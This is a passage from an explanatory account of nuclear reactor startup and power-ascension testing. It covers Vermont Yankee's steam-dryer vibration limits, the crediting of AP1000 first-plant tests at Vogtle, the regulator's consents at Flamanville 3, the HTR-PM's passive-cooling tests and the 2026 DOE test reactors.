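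Manoly (2006), in *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee*, an NRC memo, set out the rules for the ascent:

- Operators could raise power by no more than 16 megawatts an hour, about 1 percent of the original limit.
- They had to compare the gauge readings with the criteria every hour.
- They had to hold for 4 hours at each step of 40 megawatts (2.5 percent).
- They had to hold for 96 hours at each plateau of 80 megawatts (5 percent), while crews inspected the plant and the NRC's staff reviewed the dryer analysis.

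Entergy committed itself not to raise power if the staff found a safety concern. At an ordinary hold point, only the licensee's managers decide.

The criteria were curves rather than single numbers because a resonance shows up as a narrow peak at one frequency, which an average over all frequencies could hide. The Level 1 curve gave the strain at each frequency that corresponded to the fatigue limit of the dryer's metal, 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi). If a reading reached it, the operators had to reduce power until the readings fell below the curve. If a reading reached the Level 2 curve, which corresponded to 80 percent of that limit, they had to stop raising power until an engineering evaluation justified continuing.

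| Date in 2006 | Power (percent of original) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 100 | Operators begin to raise power |
| March 5 | 105 | One steam line reaches the Level 2 curve |
| March 26 | 105 | Entergy submits its evaluation |
| March 31 | 105 | NRC staff do not object to 110 percent |
| April 6 | 112.5 | The same line reaches Level 2 again, at 143 cycles a second |
| April 20 | 112.5 | Entergy submits a second evaluation |
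| April 21 | 112.5 | NRC staff do not object to 115 percent |

The written holds alone would have put the plant at 112.5 percent after about nine days. It took 33.

Both times, Entergy redrew the curves before continuing. After the first stop, it used a revised model and more precise instruments, which reduced the uncertainty and let it raise the curve. After the April stop, according to a second memo by Manoly, the measurements led Entergy to increase one of the model's uncertainties from 15 to 25 percent. The new curve was lower in most places but allowed higher peaks at the frequencies where the plant had resonated.

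An owner that can rewrite a limit after reaching it may seem to have no limit at all. In Entergy's defence, the 13,600 psi never changed, and only the conversion from pipe strain to dryer stress did. The calculated stress at the dryer's weakest point was also far below the limit. At 105 percent power it was 2,321 psi from the pressure waves and 599 from the ordinary flow. At 112.5 percent, the first figure was 2,688. That is a rise of 16 percent, when the square of the steam speed would give 15, so there was no sign of a steep threshold, although the changed uncertainty makes the comparison rough. Had all four lines risen to the new Level 1 curve, the stress at that point would have been 9,866 psi by the March analysis and 9,514 by the April one. (The first memo puts 9,866 "about 40%" below the limit, but it is 27 percent below.)

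All of these figures came from the kind of model whose validation the advisers had called poor. The best independent check came from Quad Cities 2, where Exelon had by then put instruments on a dryer. Vermont Yankee's new curve lay below the strains measured there at high frequencies but above them at some low frequencies, and the NRC's staff committed to making sure Entergy watched those low frequencies closely. The staff and their consultants from Argonne National Laboratory also reviewed each new curve before the plant raised its power further. That review is the main reason to trust the redrawn limits, since Entergy lost sales at every stop and so had an incentive to loosen them.

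The NRC later used a similar scheme at Susquehanna, a plant in Pennsylvania. The licence required the owner to write strain criteria, limit curves, hold points and their durations into the test procedure. The owner also had to send the NRC the vibration parts of that procedure, including the method for updating the curve, before it began raising power. Submitting the method in advance makes it harder for an owner to invent a convenient one after a bad reading.

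### What went into the guides

Regulatory Guide 1.20 covers vibration of the parts inside the reactor vessel during preoperational and startup testing. The third revision kept the existing advice and added lessons from the dryers, including advice on steam-line parts outside the vessel. In *Reactor Pressure Vessel Internals* (2007), part of its plan for reviewing applications, the NRC instructs its staff to consider acoustic resonance up to full licensed power, for new plants as well as uprates. The guide's fourth revision, announced in the NRC's *Comprehensive Vibration Assessment Program for Reactor Internals During Preoperational and Startup Testing* (2017), has more on flow-induced vibration and resonance.

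The industry objected to the wider scope. In the NRC's *Staff Responses to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1163*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, complained that the experience cited came only from boiling-water reactors. The staff replied that Palo Verde, a pressurized-water plant, had suffered similar vibration. A set of industry slides, *RG 1.20 Comprehensive Vibration Assessment Program for Reactor Internals*, argued that pressurized-water plants should continue to do these tests before fuel loading, when testing is safer and the openings for instrument cables are available. That argument is fair for parts that vibrate because of the coolant pumps, since the pumps run at full flow in hot functional tests. It fails for the steam system, as the institute and Westinghouse pointed out, because there is no full steam flow until the reactor supplies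 it.

The institute also objected that a startup guide should not ask for a monitoring program during normal operation. The staff kept the advice because the effects might not appear until long after the power ascent, as had happened at Quad Cities and its sister plant Dresden.

Two of the eleven plateau operations in Regulatory Guide 1.68 deal with the same hazard, and the guide refers licensees to Regulatory Guide 1.20 for details.

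### How small a step has to be

Vermont Yankee's rules allow a rough estimate of how quickly a tone could grow with power and still be caught before it passed Level 1. A reading just under Level 2, which is 80 percent of Level 1, can grow by a quarter before it passes Level 1. Operators raised power by at most 1 percent between hourly readings, so they would have caught in time any tone that took a power increase of at least 3.1 percent to double. With readings only at the 2.5 percent steps, that minimum would have been about 8 percent, and with plateaus 25 percent apart, nearly 80 percent. A program with steps that large would miss a tone that begins and peaks within 15 percent of power.

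Even a tone that grew more steeply with power would have done little harm at Vermont Yankee. At 143 cycles a second, the dryer bends about half a million times in an hour, and the operators could then reduce power. Small steps worked because the gauges responded at once and the metal took weeks or months to crack. If a fault breaks something in its first second, operators have no time to reduce power, however small the step was.

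The limit curves also depended on knowing what to measure, which the industry learned from broken dryers. In 2003 Exelon still thought the vibration was at low frequency, and the thicker plates installed in 2002 had strengthened the dryer without removing the source of the vibration. *Snap, Crackle, & Pop* (2004), a brief by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, quoted Exelon's finding that the root cause was a lack of industry experience with such failures. The group called the uprates an experiment on working plants. John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, told Nuclear Engineering International (*Upgrading & Uprating*, 2010) that dryer problems are not always connected with uprates. Some dryers did crack in the early years of ordinary operation. But the repeated damage at Quad Cities followed the uprate closely enough that the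 group's description seems fair for that plant.

Exelon eventually replaced both dryers, but by early 2006 Unit 2's new dryer had cracked near its lower edge after about six months at up to 117 percent of the original power. That spring, engineers fitted extra closed pipes to the valve branches to damp the tone at its source.

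## The first AP1000 and EPR plants

The steam dryers at Quad Cities failed in a type of reactor that owners had run for decades, but two newer designs, the French EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000, started with no operating record. Both are large pressurized-water reactors that first started up in China in June 2018, the EPR at Taishan and the AP1000 at Sanmen. Later AP1000 units started up at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, where the licensee approved each increase in power, and a later EPR started up at Flamanville, in Normandy, France, where the regulator had to consent to some of the increases.

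### Nine special tests

In most pressurized-water reactors, pumps backed by diesel generators cool the core after an accident that cuts off outside power. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to cool the core without those pumps. The reactor removes decay heat mainly through the passive residual heat removal heat exchanger, a bank of tubes in a large tank of water inside the containment. When valves open, hot water from the reactor flows into the tubes, loses heat to the water in the tank and sinks back to the reactor. Crews tested this pump-free flow, called natural circulation, at Sequoyah in 1980.

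If the reactor is losing water, two core makeup tanks supply cold borated water from above. At first, hot water from the reactor rises into these tanks and pushes the cold water down. Once steam reaches the tanks, they drain. An automatic depressurization system can then open valves in stages until the pressure is low enough for more water to flow in by gravity.

Engineers had tested these systems for the AP600, an earlier, smaller version of the design. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* adds nine special tests on finished plants, seven for the first plant only and two for the first three plants.

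| Test | Plants | When | What it verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-up of the large water tank | First | Before fuel | How heat spreads through the tank while the heat exchanger is working |
| Vibration of parts inside the reactor vessel | First | Before fuel | That the parts withstand the shaking caused by the coolant flow |
| Surge line temperatures | First | Before fuel and during the first fuel cycle | How far hot water lying above cooler water bends the pipe to the pressurizer, the heated vessel that sets the system's pressure |
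| Natural circulation through the passive heat exchanger | First | Low power | That the exchanger removes at least as much heat as the safety analysis predicts |
| Natural circulation through the steam generators | First | Low power | That the core stays cool with all the coolant pumps off |
| One control rod out of line with its group | First | 30 to 50 percent power | That the instruments notice, and that the predicted heat pattern errs on the safe side |
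| Load following | First | 100 percent power, down to 50 and back | That output can follow a day's demand without a change in boron |
| Heated core makeup tanks | First three | Before fuel | That the tanks circulate hot water, then switch to draining |
| Depressurization blowdown | First three | Before fuel | That the valves work and the force of the steam on the water tank stays within limits |

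Westinghouse's reason for running these tests only once, or three times, is that the results depend on features that are the same in every AP1000. Staff at each plant still have to measure the flow resistance of the pipes to the core makeup tanks and time how fast the tanks drain when cold. Repeating the hot tests would also use up part of the fatigue life of major components through sudden temperature changes.

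### Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1

Five of the nine tests need heat but no fuel, so crews run them during hot functional testing. An AP1000 passes through seven temperature plateaus in that phase. The first three units need an extra cycle of heating and cooling to fit the special tests in, according to the *Technical Report on Hot Functional and Startup Testing Lessons Learnt* (2021) from the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), a cooperation among national regulators.

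Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1, the first units at their sites, each went through two cycles of hot functional testing, though later AP1000s should need only one. In the first cycle, crews prepared the plants for operation, and at Sanmen 1 they also ran the vibration and surge line tests. In the second, they ran the heat exchanger, core makeup tank and depressurization tests. Both plants finished hot functional testing in 2016 and ran supplementary hot tests in 2017, before loading fuel. Sanmen 1 went critical on June 21, 2018, and reached full power 54 days later, on August 14.

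At least one special test found a fault. During the blowdown at Sanmen 1, some of the depressurization valves didn't work as expected, and the designers modified them. Ordinary tests found most of the other faults. At both plants, pipes in one safety system vibrated during hot functional testing. The designers changed the system and it then met its acceptance criteria, but the pipes vibrated again when Sanmen 1 started up. Crews mostly fixed this by retightening fasteners, though the system still needs regular checks during outages.

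Operators also noticed noise and some vibration in the main control room as Sanmen 1 moved up its power plateaus, and both stopped when they reduced power. Steam flowing through the main steam lines caused the noise, and the building's structure carried it. The pipes were vibrating well within their limits, so the plant kept running. At Vogtle, then under construction, the owner moved the branch lines for some relief valves and changed the type of valve on them. Steam passing branches of this general kind had produced the damaging tone at Quad Cities.

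MDEP reports two faults from Sanmen 2 alone. In one, operators followed a faulty written procedure for the plant's direct-current safety power supply and lost power, which set off safety features. The licensee revised the procedure and trained the operators on the changes. The other occurred during a test in which the crew shut the reactor down from outside the control room. The valves that regulate feedwater responded wrongly and cut it off, but the crew recovered and completed the test. American regulators noted the valve fault as something to watch for at later units, and NRC inspectors found no problem when they observed the same test at Vogtle 3 in 2023.

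A team from China's regulator inspected 79 tests on site at Sanmen 1, 32 of them startup tests. The NRC requires a review of at least four startup test procedures.

### When one plant can stand in for another

A single test can settle a question about the design. If the core makeup tanks are badly proportioned, every AP1000 has the same fault and the first test will show it. Building mistakes are different. Suppose a mistake affects one unit in five. The chance that tests on three units will find it is

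1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

and even three good results say little about whether the fourth unit was built correctly.

The regulators' common position of April 2018 follows this distinction. It sets 21 preconditions for crediting a test at one plant to another, one of which is that tests of correct manufacture and installation must always be done on the unit itself. The central requirement is that the two plants and their operating conditions be so similar that no remaining difference affects the result. The licensee must assess this itself and approve the credit before it applies. It must also have access to the test data and compare quality assurance at the two plants, and both it and its regulator must have had the chance to watch the test.

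Vogtle's licensee, Southern Nuclear, had planned to run the nine tests. It changed its mind late and sent the NRC four requests, one in August 2018 and three between April and July 2019. The NRC spent five to six months on each and approved the last in January 2020. The first approval came with an exemption from part of the certified design, which the agency announced in *Crediting Previously Completed First Plant and First Three Plant Tests* (2019).

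MDEP's *Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position on FPOT for AP1000* (2021) checks those requests against the 21 preconditions. Eleven were met, two were partly met, five didn't apply and three were not met. (One of the five also appears in MDEP's list of those that were met, but its discussion treats it as not applicable.) The three failures were:

- No independent panel of experts had overseen the tests, which the common position asks for when a test concerns a critical safety function.
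- Westinghouse had made no formal statement that later units could skip the tests.
- Nobody had considered what Vogtle's operators would lose by not running them.

The missing panel seems the most serious of the three, since Westinghouse and Southern Nuclear produced most of the case for credit and both gained from it. Southern Nuclear decided too late to arrange one. MDEP concluded that the panel should become optional and that the condition about operators could be dropped, because operators get enough practice from their training and the remaining tests. Loosening conditions after a case has failed them invites suspicion, though these were guidance and American law required none of them. The common position also asks for a cost-benefit analysis, about which MDEP remarked that "it always costs less not to do the test". That is a good reason to want someone independent to check the argument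 for skipping one.

At Vogtle, the NRC's staff did much of that checking. *Audit Report for Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Units 3 and 4* (Rankin, 2019) describes a ten-week audit of the request that covered both natural circulation tests, the control rod test and load following. Southern Nuclear's people had watched all four tests from Sanmen 1's control room. The NRC staff noticed that the request left out the valves that start the flow through the passive heat exchanger, and asked for clarification. Southern Nuclear replied that the valves at both plants were made to the same specification. The staff also questioned a Westinghouse evaluation marked "preliminary" and got the final version.

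Vogtle no longer matched Sanmen exactly; their relief valve branches differed, for example. Westinghouse therefore had to look for design changes made at only one site, and it found none that affected the natural circulation tests.

In the control rod test, a detector outside the core gave too low a final reading. Westinghouse judged the detector's response acceptable, and the staff agreed. The heat exchanger performed at least as well as the pessimistic safety analysis predicted. Westinghouse also repeated its calculation with inputs adjusted to the actual test conditions, which is a fairer test of the model.

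The surge line was a simpler case. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for that request relies on the two plants using the same heatup and cooldown procedures, because those determine how hot and cool water settle in the pipe. Sanmen's measurements would then be used to calculate fatigue in Vogtle's pipe.

The NRC has since extended the idea of borrowed results to data from government reactor projects, in the rule it finalized in October 2026.

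### A test that every unit was meant to run

In September 2019 Southern Nuclear went further and asked to drop a natural circulation test, one of the ITAAC that every AP1000 was supposed to pass before fuel loading. In the test, the crew would heat the reactor's water to at least 540°F (282°C), leave the coolant pumps off, and let the passive heat exchanger cool the system to 420°F (216°C).

This test checks the installed equipment, so Sanmen's results alone could not replace it. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for this request notes that the agency had relied on the test when it approved the design. The staff also called the request inconsistent with Regulatory Guide 1.68, which recommends natural circulation tests but does not require them, so they could still consider the request as an alternative.

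Southern Nuclear proposed to check separately the factors that determine natural circulation (temperature difference, height and pipe resistance). Crews would confirm that the water was above 400°F in the supply pipe and below 220°F in the return pipe. A separate ITAAC covers the height. To measure the heat transfer and the resistance, they would run the coolant pumps at reduced speed to push water through the exchanger.

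Resistance links the driving force to the flow:

h = R × Q²

where h is the driving force in feet of water, Q the flow in gallons a minute, and R the resistance, which must not exceed 3.085 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose that h is 8 feet, an invented figure. The flow is then about 1,610 gallons a minute. If a badly made pipe raised R by 20 percent, the flow would drop to about 1,470, or 9 percent less. A crew that measures R with the pumps running can therefore calculate how well the exchanger would work without them.

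The NRC staff accepted that the measured resistance would represent natural circulation once the flow was established. Friction is proportionally much larger at the very start, when the water barely moves, but most of the resistance at that point comes from the outlet valves. The physical argument is convincing, and the checks are still done on each unit. But they would not show the whole sequence working together in that plant, which the NRC's design criteria require as far as practical. The full sequence had been demonstrated once for the design, at Sanmen 1.

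### Vogtle 3 in 2023

In August 2022 the NRC found that Vogtle 3 had met its ITAAC. According to *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*, a release from Southern Nuclear's parent, Southern Company, the plant needed no further NRC findings to load fuel or begin startup. POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation* reported that Vogtle 3 was the first American reactor to reach this point under Part 52. At the time, Southern Company expected commercial operation in the first quarter of 2023.

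| Event at Vogtle 3 | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading begins | October 14, 2022 | |
| First criticality | March 6, 2023 | 143 |
| Connection to the grid | April 1, 2023 | 26 |
| Full power | May 29, 2023 | 58 |
| Commercial operation | July 31, 2023 | 63 |

Half of that time passed before the first chain reaction. In January 2023 the company announced that pipes in the cooling system were vibrating during startup tests and needed a repair. In February it reported a dripping valve and a problem with the flow through the coolant pumps. MDEP doesn't name the system whose pipes vibrated in China, so it isn't clear whether Vogtle's was the same. Vogtle 4's crew found similar vibration during its startup a year later. Each plant has to test equipment like these pipes for itself, whatever the first plant's results were.

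The startup went faster after criticality. Crews tested at 25, 50 and 75 percent power and reached full power 84 days after the first chain reaction. In a planned test, they suddenly tripped the plant from 100 percent power to see how fast the turbine would spin without its load and whether the automatic controls would bring the plant to a stable state.

The last delay came from the generator, which uses hydrogen gas for cooling. In June the company found that a seal holding in the hydrogen had degraded, and it moved commercial operation from June to July. The NRC recorded a planned maintenance outage at the end of June, which was probably when crews made the repair. The plant was about four months behind the forecast made in August 2022.

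None of these faults was in the special features that the nine tests cover, so repeating those tests at Vogtle would probably not have found them. Repeating them would also have required an extra heat-up cycle and used up some of the plant's fatigue life.

### Three consents at Flamanville 3

The EPR relies on pumps for emergency cooling, with more backup than older plants have. Taishan 1 entered commercial operation in December 2018. Flamanville 3, the fourth EPR, loaded fuel in 2024, when two EPRs were already in service at Taishan and one in Finland. Vogtle 3 was similarly a later unit, the fifth AP1000.

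In France the nuclear safety authority, ASN, authorizes a new plant to begin service and can attach conditions to its startup. ASN's *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024) required EDF, the state-owned utility, to get the authority's consent before criticality, before exceeding 25 percent power and before exceeding 80 percent. Like American licensees, EDF also had to meet written criteria that the test crews knew in advance, and it could never rely on unavailable equipment to keep the plant safe.

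EDF had to apply for the first consent at least four working days ahead. It had to send its test results and list the temporary devices still fitted in the plant, the remaining tests, and every known defect in important equipment that it hadn't fully corrected, with a reason and a repair date for each. For the second consent, EDF mainly had to prove that the core monitoring and protection system was working and that its settings were conservative. For the third, it had to send a first version of the file after testing at 60 percent power and update it after testing at 80 percent.

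The first consent would also lapse if a new problem threatened the startup and ASN considered the repair significant, and EDF would then have to apply again. At Chernobyl, the crew ran the turbine test at less than a third of the planned power without needing anyone outside the plant to approve the change. EDF also had to report to ASN at least once a week until the reactor reached full power, and every year it has to summarize the lessons from other EPRs. A similar requirement might have helped the engineer whose warning about Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island.

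The first of the dates below is the day after ASN's decision.

| Event at Flamanville 3 | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel loading begins | May 8, 2024 | |
| First criticality | September 3, 2024 | 118 |
| Connection to the grid | December 21, 2024 | 109 |
| Consent to exceed 25 percent | January 31, 2025 | 41 |
| Consent to exceed 80 percent | December 12, 2025 | 315 |
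| Full power | December 14, 2025 | 2 |

The Flamanville EPR took 467 days to go from criticality to full power, more than five times as long as Vogtle 3. The regulator's reviews account for very little of that time. According to ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025), EDF asked on January 21 to go above 25 percent power, added to its request on January 29, and received consent on January 31. (ASN had become part of a merged authority, ASNR, that month.) According to ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025), EDF made its request for 80 percent on December 2 and received an answer on December 12. Each review took ten days, and EDF was still updating its request for most of that time.

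Most of the delay came from problems at the plant. The reactor tripped the day after its first criticality, which EDF blamed on incorrectly configured equipment. In June 2025 EDF shut it down until the autumn to work on the valves that protect the reactor's cooling system from excess pressure. EDF had also capped the reactor at 80 percent power as a temporary safeguard while it improved the control of the coolant temperature, and in April 2025 it asked to remove the cap (ASNR, 2025).

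ASN had let the plant start with several known defects, on condition that EDF dealt with them later. The heat exchangers that pass the plant's heat to seawater were less efficient than expected, and EDF must replace them by the first ten-year inspection. It must also replace the bodies of two steam safety valves. Earlier EPRs had shown fluctuations in the flow of water into the core, and EDF has until the end of 2026 to submit a detailed design for a device to limit them.

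The fluctuations matter because of the fuel damage at Taishan 1. In 2021, more than two years after the reactor entered service, the Chinese authorities estimated that about five of its more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* describes disturbances in the neutrons at the bottom of the vessel that could make rods leak, and a plan to fit reinforced fuel at Flamanville after its first long shutdown. Like the cracks in the dryers, these leaks take longer to appear than any startup stop allows.

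The startup program continued after the reactor reached full power. Boursorama's *Nucléaire français* (2026) reported that a storm in January 2026 blew salt spray onto the plant's electrical equipment, and that full-power tests resumed after a restart in early February. In July EDF stopped the reactor again to check two of its four main coolant pumps. On September 26 it began a 350-day inspection, during which it will replace the lid of the reactor vessel, another part with defects known before startup. *350 jours d'arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026) reported that a faulty boron meter set off the safeguard systems during that shutdown. EDF must send ASNR its final startup file within six months of restarting the reactor after the inspection, so the file may not arrive until early 2028.

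### Who should approve the next increase

One argument for the French arrangement is that EDF and Southern Nuclear both earn more when their plants reach full power sooner, and a regulator doesn't. The regulator also sees the full list of open defects while it can still refuse consent, whereas an American startup report arrives after full power. Holding at 80 percent is cheap. Running a 1,650-megawatt plant at 80 percent power instead of 100 for ten days reduces its output by about 79,000 megawatt-hours, worth roughly $3 million at the price used earlier for a delayed American plant, which is a tiny fraction of what Flamanville cost by any estimate.

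The argument against requiring a regulator's consent is that the consents had little visible effect. ASNR gave the same brief reasons for both power increases: EDF's file was satisfactory, and ASNR's spot checks had found nothing to prevent the plant from going higher. EDF's internal committees had already reviewed the physics test results. The faults that stopped the plant appeared between the consents, and EDF didn't need a regulator to tell it to shut down. A company might also treat the regulator's approval as a substitute for its own judgment.

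The NRC checked Vogtle's ITAAC before it allowed fuel loading, spent months on each request to skip a test, and could have ordered a shutdown on any day of the startup. It concentrated its effort before startup, when a refusal would have cost the company less. That makes sense for a fifth unit, when four others already work, but with a first unit it means the regulator's approval isn't required during startup, when there is most to learn about the plant. The NRC chose a stricter arrangement for the restart of Three Mile Island 1 and the uprate at Vermont Yankee.

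The speed of the two startups is poor evidence for either side, because Flamanville would have been slow without any consents. The power levels at which consent is required also matter. ASNR's last consent came at 80 percent power, and EDF reached 100 percent two days later. At Vermont Yankee, the NRC's staff had a say at every 5 percent. The tone at Quad Cities began and grew during a power increase of less than 18 percent, so a similar fault in an EPR could have started after ASNR's last consent.

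## Reactors that are not cooled by water

The crews who started the first AP1000s and EPRs could draw on decades of experience with pressurized-water reactors. They knew roughly how the fuel would behave and which pumps and valves tended to cause trouble. A crew starting a reactor cooled by helium or liquid sodium knows much less, because few such plants have run at commercial size, and Regulatory Guide 1.68 doesn't cover them. Their developers have to rely more on small test reactors, on calculations, and on how the first large plant behaves as its power rises.

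### China's pebble-bed plant

The HTR-PM at Shidao Bay, in China's Shandong province, has two helium-cooled reactors that drive one turbine and produce about 200 megawatts of electricity. Each reactor holds several hundred thousand graphite spheres, 6 centimetres wide, which move slowly down through the core. Operators return the spheres from the bottom to the top until their fuel is spent, which lets them refuel the reactors without shutting down. According to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, each sphere contains about 12,000 particles of uranium oxide. Layers of carbon and silicon carbide around each particle, a design called TRISO, hold in the fission products up to a proven limit of 1,620°C.

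The HTR-PM's first reactor reached criticality in September 2021 and its second in November. The plant reached what its owners called initial full power in December 2022, about 15 months after the first criticality. Sanmen 1, the first AP1000, took 54 days. Unfamiliar equipment probably explains part of the difference, since World Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM enters commercial operation* reports that the plant has more than 2,200 sets of first-of-a-kind equipment. The plant began commercial operation on December 6, 2023.

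A pebble-bed reactor's first core also differs from its later ones. It holds only fresh fuel, diluted with plain graphite spheres. Each fuel sphere makes up to 15 passes through the core, so the mixture of new and used fuel takes years to settle. Crews need to repeat the feedback measurements they made in the first months, for the same reason that tests of a fresh RBMK core soon went out of date.

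### Cutting the cooling at power

After the plant reached full power but before commercial operation, the crew tested its main safety claim, that decay heat will leave the core without pumps or emergency water. The heat should pass from sphere to sphere to the vessel wall, then to a cooling system around the vessel that needs no power.

Tsinghua University, the project's technical leader, dates the tests to August 13 and September 1, 2023, one on each reactor, both at 200 megawatts of heat. *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP* (Dong, 2025) dates the first test to August 23. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by Germany's nuclear safety research organization, GRS, describes the procedure. The crew switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and the feedwater pumps, and isolated the steam generators. The reactor tripped, and the crew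 then controlled only the helium pressure, to protect the equipment. The researchers reported in the journal *Joule* in July 2024 that both reactors cooled down naturally, as the designers had predicted.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a reactor had run at 200 megawatts for 30 days before the test. By the decay-heat formula used earlier, its core would give off about 45,000 megajoules in the first ten hours. The spheres weigh about 84 tonnes, and hot graphite absorbs about 1.8 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree. If no heat escaped, the average temperature would rise by about 300°C, from perhaps 600°C to 900°C. The hottest spheres would be well above that average, but the limit is 1,620°C. In a 3,400-megawatt water-cooled core that had lost its water, the first hour's decay heat would be enough to melt the fuel.

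After the first hours, the result depends on how easily heat reaches the wall. For a long cylinder that produces heat evenly, the steady temperature difference between centre and edge is

ΔT = q × R² / 4λ

where q is the heat produced in each cubic metre, R the radius and λ the conductivity. The HTR-PM's core is 3 metres wide and 11 metres high. Ten hours after a trip from 200 megawatts, q is about 11,300 watts per cubic metre. With a conductivity of 20 watts per metre per degree, a plausible round figure for a bed of hot graphite spheres, the centre would be about 320°C hotter than the edge. If the core were twice as wide and produced the same heat per cubic metre, the difference would be nearly 1,300°C. Designers therefore restrict the width of these cores, and a good result at the HTR-PM says little about a larger reactor of the same kind.

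The tests also took place below the design power, at 200 megawatts of heat per reactor. GRS gives each reactor's rating as 250 megawatts, which agrees with the researchers' power density of about 3.2 megawatts per cubic metre and a core volume of about 78 cubic metres. At 250 megawatts, the 320°C in the example becomes 400°C. That is probably still comfortable, but it is a calculation and has not been tested.

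### What the Chinese tests left out

When the HTR-PM tripped, its control rods helped to stop the chain reaction, so the tests did not isolate the effect of heat feedback. Japan has tested that effect separately at the HTTR, a 30-megawatt helium-cooled test reactor. In March 2024, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the crew stopped all the helium circulators at full power without using the shutdown system, and the reactor's power fell to about zero by itself.

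| Date | Reactor | Heat output before the test | What the crew stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HTTR | 9 MW (30 percent) | Helium circulators |
| 2022 | HTTR | 9 MW (30 percent) | Helium circulators and vessel cooling |
| August and September 2023 | HTR-PM | 200 MW (80 percent of 250) | Helium blowers and feedwater pumps |
| March 2024 | HTTR | 30 MW (100 percent) | Helium circulators |

The Japanese crew raised power in steps, as in a plateau program. Much of the 14-year gap between the circulator tests at 30 and 100 percent power was due to the long shutdown of Japan's reactors after the 2011 earthquake.

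The Chinese crew also kept the helium under pressure, which let it carry some heat around the core by natural convection. If a pipe broke and the helium escaped, the spheres would have to lose their heat by conduction and radiation alone. GRS accepts that simple calculations show this to be enough. The AVR, a 46-megawatt German pebble-bed reactor, went through a test of these conditions. Krüger, Bergerfurth and colleagues (1991) called the AVR the only nuclear power plant ever deliberately put through loss-of-coolant conditions without emergency cooling.

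Water is a different hazard because the steam generators run at a higher pressure than the helium, so a leak could push steam into the core, where it would raise k and corrode the graphite. Air could also get in and corrode the graphite, though GRS considers a large early inflow unlikely because it would take two leaks at once. GRS therefore objects to calling the whole plant inherently safe and prefers to say that it has inherently safe characteristics. That description seems right, since the tests covered one kind of accident well.

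Sharing a turbine creates another problem, because a fault in one reactor disturbs the other. Dong's team later tested power changes, a turbine trip and a reactor trip with both reactors connected, and reported that the control system kept the plant stable.

### Five American reactors in one summer

In May 2025, presidential orders called for at least three prototype reactors in the United States to reach criticality by July 4, 2026. In August 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) chose 11 projects for a pilot program in which it, rather than the NRC, authorizes the reactors. The first four reactors to reach criticality were built by Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo. Valar's Ward 250 was the second, and Aalo's reactor started up on the day of the deadline. Oklo's reactor followed in August 2026.

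Antares, Deployable Energy and Aalo built their reactors at Idaho National Laboratory, and Valar built its reactor at a state-owned site in Utah, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Oklo’s Isotope Test Reactor achieves criticality*. Oklo's reactor, Groves-1, stands on private land in Texas. Valar's design uses helium, graphite and TRISO fuel, much like the HTR-PM, and Aalo's commercial design uses liquid sodium. Unlike the other newcomers, Groves-1 is cooled by ordinary water, in an open, unpressurized pool. It went through the same DOE process as the others, and its later history is the best documented.

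### What zero-power criticality shows

With a chain reaction running at zero power, which often means a few watts, the crew can measure how much fuel the core needs to become critical and how strongly each control rod affects the reaction. It can also check whether the neutron detectors work and compare its measurements with the designers' computer model.

Suppose the model gives a k of 1.004 for the arrangement of fuel and rods at which the real core is critical. The true k is 1, so the model is 0.004 too high. That error is as large as the effect of warming the fuel by 200 degrees, at the coefficient used earlier for uranium fuel. Designers can correct the model before they rely on it for a commercial core, provided that the test core and the commercial core use similar materials in a similar arrangement. This comparison is valuable for a fuel and layout that nobody has used before, and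 crews can make it while the core holds hardly any fission products.

Running a core at a few watts provides no evidence that its cooling system works, because the core produces almost no heat. The pumps could be too small or the heat exchanger blocked, and every zero-power result would still look normal.

Engineers also learn very little about materials from a test at very low power. Suppose a test reactor runs at 10 watts and the commercial version at 30 megawatts, like Aalo's planned plant. If the cores are otherwise alike, neutrons strike the metal three million times less often in the test reactor. The test reactor would need about 8,200 years to expose its parts to as many neutrons as the commercial plant does in a day. At 10 watts, xenon doesn't build up noticeably, and the fuel doesn't swell or crack.

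A crew can measure some feedback at zero power by warming the whole core with heaters, but only tests at power can show what happens when parts of the core warm by different amounts. In an example with invented numbers, each degree of warming in the fuel lowers k by 0.00003 and each degree in the graphite raises it by 0.00002. If heaters warm everything by 10 degrees, k falls by 0.0001 and the core seems stable. But if a fault in the coolant flow at power warms the fuel by 50 degrees and the graphite by 100, k rises by 0.0005 and power climbs.

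A new reactor can still need a lot of work after it first goes critical. The HTR-PM's crew took about 23 months to get from first criticality to the test in which they cut the cooling.

### Hold points that DOE controls

DOE approved Groves-1 in several stages before the reactor had fuel. It first approved a preliminary safety analysis, which covered design and construction. It then approved a final analysis, which covered the hazards, the safety controls and the operating requirements for startup (Nuclear Engineering International, *oklo groves clears safety milestone*). A team of DOE specialists from several disciplines then carried out a readiness review, checking the facility, operating procedures, staff training and safety-management systems (Dalton, 2026, *Oklo Gets Green Light For Startup Of Texas Isotope Test Reactor*). DOE authorized fuel loading and startup in July 2026, just over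 ten months after Oklo broke ground.

These checks are similar in purpose to the NRC's checks before fuel loading, but afterwards DOE keeps more direct control than the NRC has over a plant with a combined licence. World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026) reported on November 12 that DOE had cleared the reactor's "final operations hold point". DOE therefore had to consent to part of the startup, as the French regulator did at Flamanville.

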